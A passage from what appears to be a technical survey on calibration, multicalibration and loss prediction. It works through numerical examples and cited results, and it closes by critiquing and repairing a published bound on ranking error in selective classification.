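When a classifier outputs no probability, the self-estimate uses the latent probability, P(y = 1 | answer), the share of positive labels among inputs that receive the same answer. This works if the classifier is swap-optimal, meaning no relabelling of its answers would lower its average loss.

Gollakota and colleagues prove that a classifier is swap-optimal exactly when each of its answers is a best choice given the latent probability. Such a classifier behaves like a model that predicts this probability and acts on it, so the theory for proper losses applies to it.

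For example, suppose a spam filter marks 400 of 1,000 emails as spam, and 320 of these are spam. Of the 600 it lets through, 60 are spam. The latent probabilities of spam are therefore 0.8 and 0.1. The filter gives the more likely answer for both groups, so it is swap-optimal for the 0-1 loss. Its self-estimates are an error rate of 0.2 for emails marked as spam and 0.1 for the others.

The filter may not be swap-optimal for a different loss. Suppose the loss is 1 for blocking a genuine email and 0.1 for letting spam through. The filter should then mark an email as spam only when the probability of spam is at least 10/11. At 0.8, the expected loss is 0.2 for blocking the email and 0.08 for letting it through, so the filter would do better to let everything through. Relabelling easily fixes this, which is why Gollakota and colleagues consider swap optimality a mild assumption.

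Emails with the same answer have the same latent probability and therefore the same self-estimate. A loss predictor with more information can beat that self-estimate. Suppose half of the 400 emails marked as spam come from people the recipient has written to before, and 70% of these are spam, compared with 90% of the other half. A loss predictor that uses this fact has an advantage of 0.01 on the marked emails, or 0.004 over all 1,000.

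Swap agnostic learning is a much stronger requirement than swap optimality. It compares the model with every function in some class, separately on each set of inputs that share a prediction. Gopalan, Kim and Reingold (2023) prove in *Swap Agnostic Learning, or Characterizing Omniprediction via Multicalibration* that it is equivalent to a swap version of multicalibration. Swap optimality only considers replacing one answer with another, so a classifier can satisfy it and still be miscalibrated on many subgroups.

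### More than two classes

Even with many classes, the theorem for the 0-1 loss depends only on the model's confidence and whether its prediction is correct, so errors in the probabilities of the other classes don't affect the result.

A model might give a group of skin lesions a probability of 0.6 of being harmless, 0.3 of being a treatable condition and 0.1 of being melanoma, when the true shares are 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. It answers "harmless" with a confidence of 0.6 and is right 60% of the time, so its estimate of its own error rate is correct. But a doctor who relied on its probability of melanoma would expect only a third as many melanomas as there are.

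In *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021) consider a decision maker who either gives an answer, with a loss of 0 if it is right and 1 if it is wrong, or says "I don't know" and takes a fixed loss. They show that confidence is calibrated exactly when the predictions give the correct average loss for all decisions of this type. They note that these are a tiny subset of the decisions people make, and that getting the correct average loss for every possible decision requires calibrating the full list of probabilities.

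Full calibration is much harder to check because there are so many possible lists of probabilities. With ten classes and probabilities rounded to multiples of 0.1, there are 92,378 lists but only ten confidence values. *Hierarchical Utility Calibration for Structured Multiclass Decisions* (Futami, Huang and Takeuchi, 2026) cites a proof that, without further assumptions, the number of samples needed to test full calibration grows exponentially with the number of classes.

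They build on utility calibration, a less demanding alternative that checks only the quantity that matters for a given decision. It groups inputs by the benefit the model's probabilities imply and compares that with the benefit obtained. It can also do this within subgroups. Utility calibration can still miss errors that cancel. Futami and colleagues show that when the classes form a tree, such as disease groups divided into levels of severity, the total error is exactly the sum of the errors at each branching point. An error of 0.1 in choosing the disease group can therefore offset an error of −0.1 in judging severity, so the estimated benefit is right although both steps are wrong.

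### One predictor for many losses

A company that publishes a predictor often doesn't know which losses its users care about. Training a loss predictor for each loss would be impractical, but anyone can compute a self-estimate for any loss from the prediction p(x) alone. Gollakota and colleagues therefore ask whether one predictor can have self-estimates that are hard to improve on for every loss in a class.

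They combine the weight functions for all losses in a given class into one collection. Applying the theorem to each loss in turn shows that if the multicalibration error over this collection is at most ε, no loss predictor in F has an advantage above 2ε for any loss in the class. The difficulty is that the class may contain infinitely many losses, each with its own H′.

For 1-Lipschitz losses, which never change by more than the prediction does, a finite number of tests is enough. Their H′ changes at most twice as fast as p, so a staircase with small steps approximates it well. *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction* (Okoroafor, Kleinberg and Kim, 2025) shows how to build all of these staircases from the same threshold functions, each equal to −1 below some cutoff and 1 from there up. Twenty-one of these functions are enough to approximate every H′ within 0.1. A predictor that is multicalibrated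 for every product of a loss predictor in F and one of these threshold functions is approximately multicalibrated for all 1-Lipschitz proper losses.

Gollakota and colleagues prove that patching can produce such a predictor, given a weak agnostic learner for F. If the learner reliably detects correlations of at least α, and the staircases are accurate within ε, no loss predictor in F has an advantage above

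16α + 4ε

for any 1-Lipschitz proper loss. These constants are too large for the theorem to serve as a practical recipe. Guaranteeing an advantage of at most 0.01 with α = ε = 0.0005 could take up to 4/α² = 16 million patches, each with a fresh sample.

As stated, the result does not cover the 0-1 loss, which jumps at 1/2. But the more general version allows any class of losses whose H′ functions can be approximated from a finite set. For the 0-1 loss, H′ is the negative of a single threshold function, so it is enough to include the threshold at 1/2 and add the loss's self-estimate to F.

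The class of all bounded proper losses is harder, because H′ can jump at any point between 0 and 1. Okoroafor and colleagues explain that approximating a jump well requires a function that jumps at exactly the same place, so no finite set works for all of them. This problem disappears if we are auditing a finished predictor that uses only 100 different values. Cutoffs that split those values in the same way are equivalent, so 100 thresholds cover every case.

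The same obstacle arises in omniprediction, which seeks a single predictor that leads to low losses for many users, whether or not it estimates those losses well. Liu, Luo and Ratliff (2026), in *Omniprediction for All Mixable Proper Losses and Beyond*, consider a forecaster who predicts T outcomes one at a time. They construct two simple competing predictors. For any forecaster, there is a sequence of outcomes and a bounded proper loss for which the forecaster's expected total loss exceeds the better competitor's by at least T/12. If the losses are restricted to Lipschitz losses and the 0-1 loss, however, one forecaster can keep the excess over a finite set of competitors to roughly √T for all of these losses at once.

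Omniprediction for all bounded proper losses is possible when the data are a fixed random sample rather than a sequence chosen by an adversary. Gibbs and Tibshirani prove that it takes less data than multicalibration. The best methods need about ε⁻² examples for an error of ε, while multicalibration can need ε⁻³. A developer who only wants users to make good decisions therefore doesn't need multicalibration.

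### Estimates that are right on average

Some other guarantees concern a model's estimates of its own loss but require them to be right only on average. Decision calibration, which Zhao and colleagues introduced, requires the average loss computed from the model's probabilities to equal the actual average loss for each decision rule in a chosen set. This is useful to a hospital that needs to know the total cost of a treatment policy in advance. Zhao and colleagues warn that decision calibration guarantees nothing about individual decisions.

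Proper calibration, from Okoroafor and colleagues, makes a similar requirement for all bounded proper losses at once. The error is the largest value of

|E[H′(p)(y − p)]|

over these losses, which is the largest gap between an average self-estimate and the actual average loss. They show that it is at most twice the largest error over threshold functions alone. A threshold test takes the total bias of the predictions on one side of a cutoff and subtracts the total bias on the other side.

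This formula is the loss prediction formula without the factor f − H(p). That factor lets a loss predictor change the estimate by different amounts on different inputs. In the example of groups A and B, a constant confidence of 0.8 is calibrated overall, so the self-estimates are right on average for every loss. But a loss predictor that can tell the groups apart still has an advantage of 0.01 for the 0-1 loss.

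Proper calibration is also weaker than ordinary calibration. Suppose a model uses 100 equally common predictions between 0.1 and 0.9, which are alternately 0.1 too high and 0.1 too low. The expected calibration error is 0.1. But neighbouring errors cancel on each side of any cutoff, so the largest threshold error is 0.002, and the average self-estimate is off by at most 0.004 for any proper loss with values between −1 and 1. A loss predictor that receives only p(x) can correct for the alternating errors, again with an advantage of 0.01 for the 0-1 loss.

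## When can an auxiliary predictor beat the model's confidence, and when can it not?

How much a loss predictor can gain depends on the errors in the model's confidence, not on how often the model is wrong. If a model is right half the time and always reports a confidence of 0.5, the predictor may have nothing to gain. If a model is right 99% of the time but reports 0.8, the predictor can gain an advantage of 0.19², or about 0.036.

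### The largest possible advantage

As noted earlier, the largest possible advantage is E[(s − m(φ))²], where φ is everything the loss predictor receives, including the confidence s, and m(φ) is the model's accuracy on inputs with that information. The reason is that among inputs with the same φ, s is fixed and r averages m(φ), so

E[(s − r)²] = E[(s − m(φ))²] + E[(m(φ) − r)²].

The last term is the squared error of the best loss predictor.

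Now let a(s) be the accuracy over all inputs with confidence s. Since m(φ) averages a(s) at each confidence level, the same argument gives

E[(s − m(φ))²] = E[(s − a(s))²] + E[(a(s) − m(φ))²].

The first part is the squared calibration error, which recalibration can remove. The second is the grouping loss visible through φ, meaning the variation in accuracy at a given confidence that φ reveals. (If φ includes p(x), this covers any difference in accuracy between "spam" and "not spam" answers at the same confidence.)

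Kull and Flach (2015), in *Novel Decompositions of Proper Scoring Rules for Classification*, proved the general result behind this split, which is that the expected value of any strictly proper loss is the sum of a calibration loss, a grouping loss and an irreducible loss that remains even when the true probabilities are predicted. Perez-Lebel and colleagues then divided the grouping loss into a part explained by a chosen partition of the inputs and a part that remains within the partition's regions.

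Kull and Flach give an example with eight inputs and two features. Their first model uses only one of the features. In terms of confidence, its predictions look like this:

| Number of inputs | Confidence | Accuracy at that confidence | True probability of being correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The Brier score of 0.25 is the sum of 0.031 from calibration error, 0.031 from grouping loss, and 0.188 from chance. (Kull and Flach's figures are twice as large because they use Brier's original formula.) Recalibration can therefore gain 0.031. A loss predictor that is also given the unused feature can distinguish the first row from the second and gain 0.0625.

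In the running example of groups A and B, confidence is always 0.8, while accuracy is 0.9 on A and 0.7 on B, so the calibration error is zero and the grouping loss is 0.01. A loss predictor's possible gain from this 0.01 depends on how well φ identifies the groups. Suppose φ provides only a clue that points to the right group for 80% of the questions in each group. Accuracy is then 0.86 where the clue points to A and 0.74 where it points to B, so the visible grouping loss is 0.06² = 0.0036, and the predictor cannot gain the other 0.0064.

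Perez-Lebel and colleagues correct for two effects that inflate estimates of grouping loss. The first comes from putting nearby confidence values into the same bin. If a perfectly calibrated model's confidence is spread evenly between 0.7 and 0.8, treating that range as a single level creates an apparent grouping loss of about 0.0008. The second is sampling noise. With 30 answers per region, the measured accuracies would have a variance of about 0.005 even if the true accuracy were 0.8 in every region.

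### Where there is something to gain

A loss predictor can most easily beat the model's confidence when the model is overconfident by about the same amount everywhere. Kull and Flach call the part of the calibration loss that comes from a wrong average the adjustment loss. For confidence and the Brier score, it is the square of the difference between average confidence and overall accuracy. In their eight-input example, average confidence is 0.8 and accuracy is 0.625, so the adjustment loss is 0.175² = 0.0306, almost all of the calibration loss. A loss predictor could gain that much by adding 0.175 to every self-estimate, without using the input.

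In mixed groups, the loss predictor has to distinguish inputs that have the same confidence. Sometimes it can do so only with information the base model didn't have. Gollakota and colleagues point out that a model can be multicalibrated for complex functions of its own inputs and still not be multicalibrated for simple functions of inputs it was not given. In the earlier X-ray example, the doctors' notes help only if they predict errors among scans with the same confidence. A note that an image is blurred adds nothing if the model's confidence is already lower by the right amount on blurred images.

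A loss predictor may also do better because it can represent a pattern that a simpler one cannot. In the earlier example with four cells, confidence is 0.8 everywhere, but accuracy is 0.9 for inputs in both A and B or in neither, and 0.7 for the rest. An additive model, which assigns one correction for being in A and another for being in B, gains nothing because average accuracy is 0.8 inside and outside each group, so both corrections are zero. A decision tree that splits on A and then on B has a separate leaf for each cell and gains the full 0.01. Software that builds trees one split at a time may still miss this tree, because neither split improves the fit until the other has been made.

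The fifth case is a change in the data after training. Suppose 80% of the questions now come from group B, with the accuracy in each group unchanged. Overall accuracy falls to 0.74. The largest possible advantage is still 0.01, since confidence is still off by 0.1 on every question, but 0.0036 of it is now calibration error that recalibration could remove. A model that reported 0.9 on A and 0.7 on B would have stayed calibrated under any mix of the two groups, as long as accuracy within each group did not change.

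Perez-Lebel and colleagues found evidence that shifts of this kind matter. They tested 15 image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They found little or no grouping loss on ordinary ImageNet validation images, but substantial grouping loss for most of the networks on paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions of the same objects. Recalibration did not remove it, and one recalibrated network was still strongly overconfident on some of the images and underconfident on others. A language model they tested on classifying questions by topic showed the same contrast between topics it had been trained on and new ones. Their estimates are lower bounds that depend on how they divided the inputs, so the results on familiar data don't prove that the confidence there was right for every group.

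A loss predictor is also vulnerable to shifts. In the running example, suppose it learned error rates of 0.1 on A and 0.3 on B, and accuracy on B later rises to 0.9. The self-estimate of 0.2 is now off by 0.1 everywhere, which adds 0.01 to its average squared error. The loss predictor is right on A but off by 0.2 on B, which adds 0.02, so its advantage is now −0.01.

### Where there is nothing to gain

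If the confidence equals m(φ) on every input, the largest possible advantage is zero, and any change to the self-estimate makes it worse by the average square of the change. A trained loss predictor will usually make some changes because it fits noise, so its advantage should be slightly negative. Suppose a model's confidence and accuracy are both 0.8 in each of 20 groups, and a developer estimates each group's error rate from 50 answers. Each estimate has a variance of 0.16/50, so the expected advantage is −0.0032.

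That result holds only for the information in φ, and new information may reveal more about the model's errors. If the remaining errors are pure chance, no information can help. A model that predicts fair coin tosses with a confidence of 0.5 has a Brier score of 0.25, and no loss predictor can improve on its self-estimate. If the model instead reported a confidence of 0.9, a loss predictor could reduce the expected squared error of the self-estimate by 0.4² = 0.16 by predicting an error rate of 0.5.

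A loss predictor can also fail because its class is too weak to express the pattern, as the additive model does in the four-cell example. Finding no advantage is therefore evidence only about the class of loss predictors tried and the training method's ability to search it.

### Predictors that do not see the confidence

A loss predictor that receives the input but not the model's confidence can do worse than the self-estimate even if it is the best of its kind. Let g(x) be its estimate of the probability that the answer is correct, so that it predicts a loss of 1 − g(x). If an estimate is calibrated, its squared error is the variance of r minus the variance of the estimate. When both s and g are calibrated, the advantage is therefore

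Var(g) − Var(s).

The input-only predictor beats the model's confidence only if its estimates vary more than that confidence does. The invented examples below have two groups of equal size, and in each group the model's confidence is 0.6 half the time and 0.9 the other half. The first model is the one that was calibrated and multiaccurate but not multicalibrated.

| | A at 0.6 | A at 0.9 | B at 0.6 | B at 0.9 | Best advantage from group only | Best advantage from group and confidence |
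|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, first model | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.0 | −0.0225 | 0.01 |
| Accuracy, second model | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.85 | −0.02 | 0.0025 |

The second model is underconfident by 0.05 on A and overconfident by 0.05 on B. A predictor that sees only the group correctly estimates an accuracy of 0.8 on A and 0.7 on B, but it misses the much larger difference between answers with confidence 0.6 and 0.9. Training the predictor on the error s − r and adding its output to the self-estimate fixes this.

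Ruling out an advantage for input-only predictors takes less than multicalibration. Expanding the squares gives

adv = 2E[(s − r)s] − 2E[(s − r)g] − E[(g − s)²].

The last term can only lower the advantage. Dropping it, which is also the step behind one half of Gollakota and colleagues' theorem, leaves

adv ≤ 2|E[(s − r)s]| + 2|E[(s − r)g]|.

The second term is small if the confidence is multiaccurate for the class that contains g. The first term is a single average of the errors, each weighted by the confidence. If both averages are at most 0.001 in absolute value for every g in the class, no predictor in the class has an advantage above 0.004.

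The first average can be zero even if the confidence is not calibrated. Suppose a model reports confidences of 0.6, 0.75 and 0.9 equally often, with accuracies of 0.55, 0.85 and 0.85. The errors s − r then average 0.05, −0.1 and 0.05, and their average weighted by confidence is (0.03 − 0.075 + 0.045)/3 = 0. A predictor given the confidence could gain 0.005 by correcting the confidence at each level, but one that uses only features unrelated to the confidence or to correctness could gain nothing.

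Calibrated multiaccuracy is therefore more than enough for this purpose. If the calibrated multiaccuracy error is at most ε, both averages are at most ε, so no input-only predictor in the class has an advantage above 4ε. Lu and colleagues list other results, including omniprediction guarantees, that researchers first derived from multicalibration and later from this weaker condition. Calibrated multiaccuracy can also take fewer labelled examples to achieve than multicalibration.

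The condition has to hold for confidence and correctness, so multiaccuracy of the predicted probability p(x) is not enough. Filter 2 in the earlier spam example predicted the overall share of spam correctly, but its confidence was 0.8 and its accuracy was 0.7. A predictor that always returns 0.7 beats the filter's confidence by 0.01 in squared error, without using any information about the email.

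Multiaccuracy also loses its advantage over multicalibration as the class of predictors grows. The confidence is a function of the input, so a predictor powerful enough to reproduce the base model can compute it. If the class can do this and combine the confidence with other features, multiaccuracy for that class amounts to multicalibration. Multiaccuracy is therefore useful when the input-only predictor is much simpler than the model.

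### The dilemma for loss heads

A network with a built-in loss predictor has two outputs, or heads, one for the label and one for the loss. Gollakota and colleagues observe that in classification, at least one of the following must hold once training is complete:

- The loss head has little advantage over the self-estimate, which anyone can compute without it.
- The main prediction could be better, and the difference between the loss head's output and the self-estimate identifies where.

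For a binary classifier and the 0-1 loss, we can make the improvement by replacing the confidence with 1 − f, where f is the error rate the loss head predicts, and switching to the other answer if 1 − f is below 1/2. The Brier score then falls by exactly the loss head's advantage. Suppose the network answers "spam" with a confidence of 0.6 on some emails, and the loss head correctly predicts an error rate of 0.7. Switching the answer to "not spam" raises accuracy on those emails from 30% to 70%.

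With more than two classes, the loss head can still correct the confidence, but it may not improve the answer. A predicted error rate of 0.7 means that the chosen class is probably wrong, but it doesn't identify the right one.

Gollakota and colleagues consider the first outcome ideal for a finished model, but they suggest that a loss head could still be useful during training. Training the two heads together may change what the shared layers learn, and the loss head may reveal complicated regions where multicalibration fails in time to correct them. They compare this to generative adversarial networks, in which one network learns to produce realistic data and a second learns to distinguish that data from real examples. The second network helps during training, although ideally it can no longer tell the difference at the end. Their suggestion is reasonable, but they do not test it experimentally.

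The dilemma also depends on both heads having the same information. It does not apply to a loss predictor that receives a doctor's notes, or to image segmentation models that produce no self-estimate. Even where it applies, a user who cannot retrain the base model may still want a separate loss predictor.

### Does ordinary training remove the advantage?

Training a classifier usually means minimising a proper loss, and every correction that a loss predictor reveals would lower the squared loss. It therefore seems possible that a well-trained network has no such corrections left. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks*, proved a version of this. They consider networks with n nodes, and weight functions that a smaller network with k nodes can compute from the input and the prediction. For any α > 0, and for all but at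 most

(k + 2)/α

values of n, every n-node network whose squared loss is within ε of the best possible for its size has a multicalibration error of at most √(α + ε).

The proof works because a slightly larger network can include the correction. If an n-node network has a multicalibration error of β, adding the k nodes that compute the witness and two more to keep the result between 0 and 1 lowers the squared loss by at least β². The best possible loss lies between 0 and 1 and never rises as networks grow, so there are few sizes at which adding k + 2 nodes lowers it by more than α. At every other size, a network close to the best possible loss can have only a small multicalibration error.

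For k = 98 and α = 0.0001, there are at most a million exceptional sizes, or 0.1% of all sizes up to a billion nodes. At any other size, a network with the lowest possible loss has a multicalibration error of at most 0.01. The bound for loss prediction is tighter. If a k-node network can compute the correction to p(x) that a loss predictor implies, making the full correction lowers the squared loss by exactly the loss predictor's advantage. The advantage is therefore at most α + ε, which is 0.0001 here.

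Adding a small penalty for each node removes the exceptions. In this example, the penalty would be one millionth per node, and the chosen network would need at most a million nodes. Błasiok and colleagues also extend the result to other proper losses, including log loss.

They could not show that the limit on the number of exceptional sizes is the best possible for neural networks, but they proved that it is, up to a constant factor, for a simpler class of models. In their construction, the label is the majority value of many independent random bits, and a model's size is the number of bits it may read. With 101 bits, a model that reads at most 100 always misses at least one bit that is correlated with the label, so for every size from 0 to 100, even the best model has a multiaccuracy error above 0.03 against functions of a single bit. Proving a smaller limit for neural networks would therefore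 require using more of their special properties.

The theorem describes what networks can represent, and it assumes unlimited data and computing power. It does not establish whether stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, finds a network whose loss is close enough to the best possible, or how many examples that would take. Simpler models may not benefit. Even the best logistic regression can be miscalibrated, because the corrected model may no longer be a logistic regression. The guarantee also applies only to the loss and the data distribution used in training. A language model that predicts the next word of web text well may still have poorly calibrated confidence in its answers to exam questions. Błasiok and colleagues warn against concluding that minimizing loss is enough to make a model fair. The groups must be identifiable from the input, and the guarantee is weaker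 for small groups.

*Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (Jin, Ngo and colleagues, 2025) turns the idea into a practical correction for a finished model. The method fits many small decision trees, each of which splits once on the model's prediction and once on membership in a listed group, and adds their outputs to the prediction. If repeating the whole procedure would lower the squared loss by at most ε, the multicalibration error is at most √ε, plus an allowance for rounding. In six tasks, repeating it lowered the test loss by no more than 0.0001.

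After ordinary training, the correction reduced the model's multicalibration error in five of the six tasks. These results are not a fair test of the theorem about large networks, because three of the tasks used simple linear models. The largest improvement was in classifying skin lesions, where the squared loss fell from 0.226 to 0.148. But the original model was trained on images from one source, and the correction was fitted on images from another. The correction also used the patient's age and sex and the location of the lesion, which the original model had not received. The improvement could come from correcting ordinary miscalibration, adjusting to the new image source, using the extra information, or a combination of these.

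Jin and colleagues also give an example in which one round fails. An input belongs to each of three groups independently with probability 1/2. Part of the true probability is a sum of separate contributions from the groups, and the rest is a bonus, say 0.4, for belonging to an odd number of them. The original model predicts the same value everywhere, so splitting on its prediction doesn't help, and the trees can only add up separate effects of the three groups. The trees get the sum right but replace the bonus with its average of 0.2, so every prediction is 0.2 too high or too low.

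A second round corrects this completely. After the first round, each of the eight combinations of groups has a different prediction, so splitting on the prediction identifies the combination. The squared loss falls by 0.04. A developer can check whether one round was enough by running another and seeing whether the loss falls on fresh data.

*On the Convergence of Multicalibration Gradient Boosting* (2026) gives a similar guarantee for methods that add corrections one step at a time. It bounds the multicalibration error by the amount that one more exact step could lower the loss, for both squared loss and log loss. The bound applies to error on the training sample, so a developer still needs fresh data to tell whether the error is small on new inputs.

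## Does a small advantage mean the model knows which answers to withhold?

Confidence is often used to decide which answers to withhold. A medical classifier might label the scans on which its confidence is highest and leave the others to a radiologist. Only the order of the confidence values matters for this, while a loss predictor's advantage depends on the values themselves. A model can put its answers in exactly the right order and still leave a loss predictor a large advantage. A small advantage limits how bad the order can be, but only if it holds for the best possible loss predictor, and the limit is weak when the model answers few inputs.

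### Answering only the most confident share

In selective classification, a model answers some inputs and withholds its answer on the rest. The coverage c is the share of inputs it answers. The model usually answers the inputs where its confidence is highest, with ties broken at random.

The best choice at any coverage is to answer the inputs with the highest true probability of being correct, q(x). Statisticians have studied the search for such a best share as a classification problem in its own right, for example in *Ranking the best instances*. The ranking error is the accuracy a model loses by choosing according to its confidence instead:

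ranking error = (average q over the best share c) − (average q over the answered share c).

In the running example of groups A and B, every question has the same confidence, so at half coverage the model answers a random half of them and gets 80% right. Answering only group A would raise its accuracy to 90%, so the ranking error is 0.1, even though the model is perfectly calibrated overall.

In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot treat ranking error as one part of the selective classification gap. This gap is the difference in accuracy between the model and an oracle that answers every question the model gets right before any that it gets wrong. In the example, the oracle would be 100% accurate at half coverage, so the gap is 0.2. Half of this is ranking error and the rest is chance, because 10% of the answers in group A are wrong and nothing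 identifies them in advance. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) adopts this breakdown and argues that ranking error is the main obstacle for language models, since larger models and more data reduce some of the other parts.

### Why recalibration does little for the order

If a correction φ is strictly increasing, φ(s(x)) exceeds φ(t) exactly when s(x) exceeds t, so the model answers the same inputs at every coverage and its ranking error cannot change. *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) proves this for a procedure that decides which of an automated judge's verdicts to accept without human review. Some of the judge's scores put failures and successes in the wrong order, and the paper concludes that no amount of calibration data could fix this.

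A correction that rises only in steps can do harm by creating ties, where answers with different confidences are given the same one. Suppose half of the answers in a bin have a confidence of 0.82 and an accuracy of 0.78, and the other half have a confidence of 0.88 and an accuracy of 0.9. Histogram binning gives them all a confidence of 0.84, so the model can no longer answer the more accurate half first. Rabanser and Papernot list histogram binning among the methods that preserve order, but warn against it for this reason. Using the original confidence to break ties avoids the problem.

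Temperature scaling keeps inputs in the same order of confidence when there are two classes, but not always when there are more. In an example from the same paper, a network's raw outputs for three classes are (−2, −3, −3) on one input and (0, −0.1, −3) on another. Without scaling, its confidence is 0.576 on the first and 0.512 on the second. At a temperature of 3, its confidence is 0.411 on the first and 0.428 on the second, which reverses the order. A higher temperature shifts probability from the top class to the others, and the first input has two other classes close enough to the top one to gain from this.

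Rabanser and Papernot argue that such swaps are rare because any two inputs have equal confidence only at isolated temperatures. This doesn't follow, because raising the temperature from 1 to 3 passes every such temperature in between and could swap many pairs.

Their experiments support the claim that the effect is small. According to the tables in Rabanser's thesis, temperature scaling reduced the calibration error of a small convolutional network on CIFAR-100 from 0.142 to 0.008, but the gap, averaged over all coverages, fell only from 0.086 to 0.085. An ensemble of five such networks had a higher calibration error than the scaled network (0.019) but a smaller gap (0.065).

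*Post-Calibration Reliability Reranking of Relevance Decisions via Label-wise Monotone Projection* (2026) reports more mixed results. It measures the error rate on answered inputs, averaged over all coverages. In one comparison, temperature scaling reduced the calibration error from 0.183 to 0.013 but left this average unchanged at 0.385. In another, the average fell from 0.605 to 0.557, which is too large to ignore.

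Selective classification also doesn't require calibrated confidence. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) defines a weaker condition, rank-calibration, which requires lower-confidence answers to be wrong at least as often as higher-confidence ones. The paper proves that under this condition, raising the confidence threshold never raises the error rate on the remaining answers. But rank-calibration doesn't guarantee the best order either. A constant confidence of 0.8 on groups A and B satisfies it, because there is only one confidence level.

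### A claimed bound and its proof

Rabanser and Papernot claim that loss prediction limits the ranking error. Take any class F of loss predictors that receive the input and the model's prediction. According to their corollary, the ranking error at every coverage is at most

√(2 × best advantage in F).

For example, if no loss predictor in F had an advantage above 0.0002, the ranking error could not exceed 0.02. Rabanser's thesis contains the same corollary and proof.

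The proof uses a weight function δ to mark the mistakes in the selection. It is 1 on unanswered inputs that belong to the best share, −1 on answered inputs that don't, and 0 elsewhere. The proof correctly expresses the ranking error as E[rδ]/c. It then bounds this by the multicalibration error and applies the equivalence theorem of Gollakota and colleagues, but four of the proof's steps fail.

- It replaces correctness with the difference y − h between the label and the model's answer, but uses a sign that is right only when the answer is 0. Suppose the model wrongly selects some inputs on which it errs 20% of the time, and it answers 1 on half of them and 0 on the other half. The differences average −0.2 and 0.2, so they cancel, and the errors disappear from the formula.
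- It assumes that δ belongs to the theorem's class of weight functions, C, because its values lie between −1 and 1. But C contains only the differences between the loss predictors in F and the self-estimate, multiplied by a sign that depends on the answer.
- It drops the factor 1/c on the grounds that c is at most 1. Dividing by c makes the expression larger, so this step understates the bound tenfold at 10% coverage.
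- The theorem bounds the multicalibration error using the best advantage in the enlarged class F′. The proof substitutes the best advantage in F, which can be smaller.

The claim itself is also false, as the earlier example with four cells shows. In that example, confidence is 0.8 everywhere, accuracy is 0.9 in two cells and 0.7 in the other two, and additive loss predictors gain nothing. If F contains only such predictors, the corollary implies a ranking error of 0. But when the model answers half of the inputs, it is right on 80% of those it answers, although it could be right on 90%.

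This counterexample also works without ties. Suppose the confidence is 0.801 in the two cells with an accuracy of 0.7, and 0.799 in the two cells with an accuracy of 0.9. If each loss predictor adds its corrections for A and B to the self-estimate, the best advantage is still 0, because the errors in confidence cancel inside and outside each group. At half coverage the model now answers only the questions in the two less accurate cells, so its accuracy is 0.7 and its ranking error is 0.2.

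### A bound that holds

The idea can be repaired by using the best possible loss predictor, whose advantage is M = E[(s − q)²], and keeping the dependence on coverage. Lee (2025), in *Role Support in Knowledge-Graph Error Ranking*, proves a bound for estimated error probabilities that, in terms of confidence, becomes

ranking error ≤ √(2 · min(c, 1 − c) · M) / c.

Lee describes the argument as elementary. It needs only the same δ and three steps.

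1. Since r averages q(x) on each input, c times the ranking error is E[qδ], which equals E[(q − s)δ] + E[sδ].
2. The answered inputs have the highest total confidence of any share c, so E[sδ] cannot be positive. That leaves c × ranking error ≤ E[(q − s)δ].
3. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, E[(q − s)δ] is at most √M × √E[δ²]. The best share and the answered share are the same size, so δ is 1 as often as it is −1. Neither can happen on more than a share c of the inputs, or on more than 1 − c. Hence E[δ²] is at most 2 · min(c, 1 − c).

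Random choices among ties don't affect the argument, because δ then averages the possible selections and still lies between −1 and 1.

The table gives the largest ranking error that the bound allows.

| Coverage | M = 0.01 | M = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.447 | 0.045 |
| 50% | 0.200 | 0.020 |
| 80% | 0.079 | 0.008 |
| 95% | 0.033 | 0.003 |
| Original claim, any coverage | 0.141 | 0.014 |

The bound is weak at low coverage because errors on a few inputs can affect the whole selection. Suppose a model has a confidence of 0.8 on every input, but its accuracy is 1 on 1% of inputs and 0.8 on the rest. M is then 0.01 × 0.2² = 0.0004, and the original formula would limit the ranking error to 0.028. At 1% coverage, the model could be right every time by answering only that 1% of inputs. Because its confidence is the same everywhere, it chooses at random and is right 80.2% of the time on average,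 so the ranking error is 0.198. The repaired bound is 0.283.

At high coverage, the model withholds few answers, so there are few to swap. Once coverage exceeds about 62%, the repaired bound is smaller than the original formula, √(2M), so the original holds if it uses the best possible loss predictor. Below that level, it can fail even with that predictor. In the example with confidences of 0.799 and 0.801, M is 0.101², or about 0.0102. The actual ranking error is 0.2, which exceeds the original formula's 0.143 and is just below the repaired bound of 0.202.

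Lee also gives a simpler bound. If a confidence score is never off by more than ε, the ranking error is at most 2ε · min(c, 1 − c)/c. With ε = 0.05, a model that answers 80% of inputs (c = 0.8) loses at most 2.5 percentage points of accuracy through bad ordering.

The difficulty in practice is that nobody can measure M directly. A trained loss predictor's true advantage is at most M, so a low value doesn't rule out a large ranking error. It does so only if the class is rich enough to correct the selection. Suppose F contains a loss predictor that lowers the self-estimate by the right amount where δ is 1 and raises it by the same amount where δ is −1. The earlier formula for the best step length then gives it an advantage of at least

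(c × ranking error)² / (2 · min(c, 1 − c)),

so the repaired bound holds with the best advantage in F in place of M. The additive predictors in the four-cell example include no such correction.

The bound also holds when a loss predictor receives only limited information φ, which includes the confidence. We replace q with m(φ), the accuracy among inputs with the same φ. M then becomes the best advantage possible with φ, and the bound limits how much accuracy any reordering based on φ could add.

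### A large advantage with a perfect order

A large advantage doesn't prove that a model ranks its inputs poorly, although Rabanser and Papernot also describe it as proof. A model's confidence can be miscalibrated and still rank its inputs correctly. Suppose a model has a confidence of 0.95 on one half of its inputs, where it is right 90% of the time, and 0.85 on the other half, where it is right 70% of the time. Assume that nothing else affects its accuracy. The model ranks the more accurate half first, so its ranking error is zero at every coverage. Yet the best loss predictor has an advantage of (0.05² + 0.15²)/2 = 0.0125, more than the 0.01 available in the running example, where the ranking error is 0.1.

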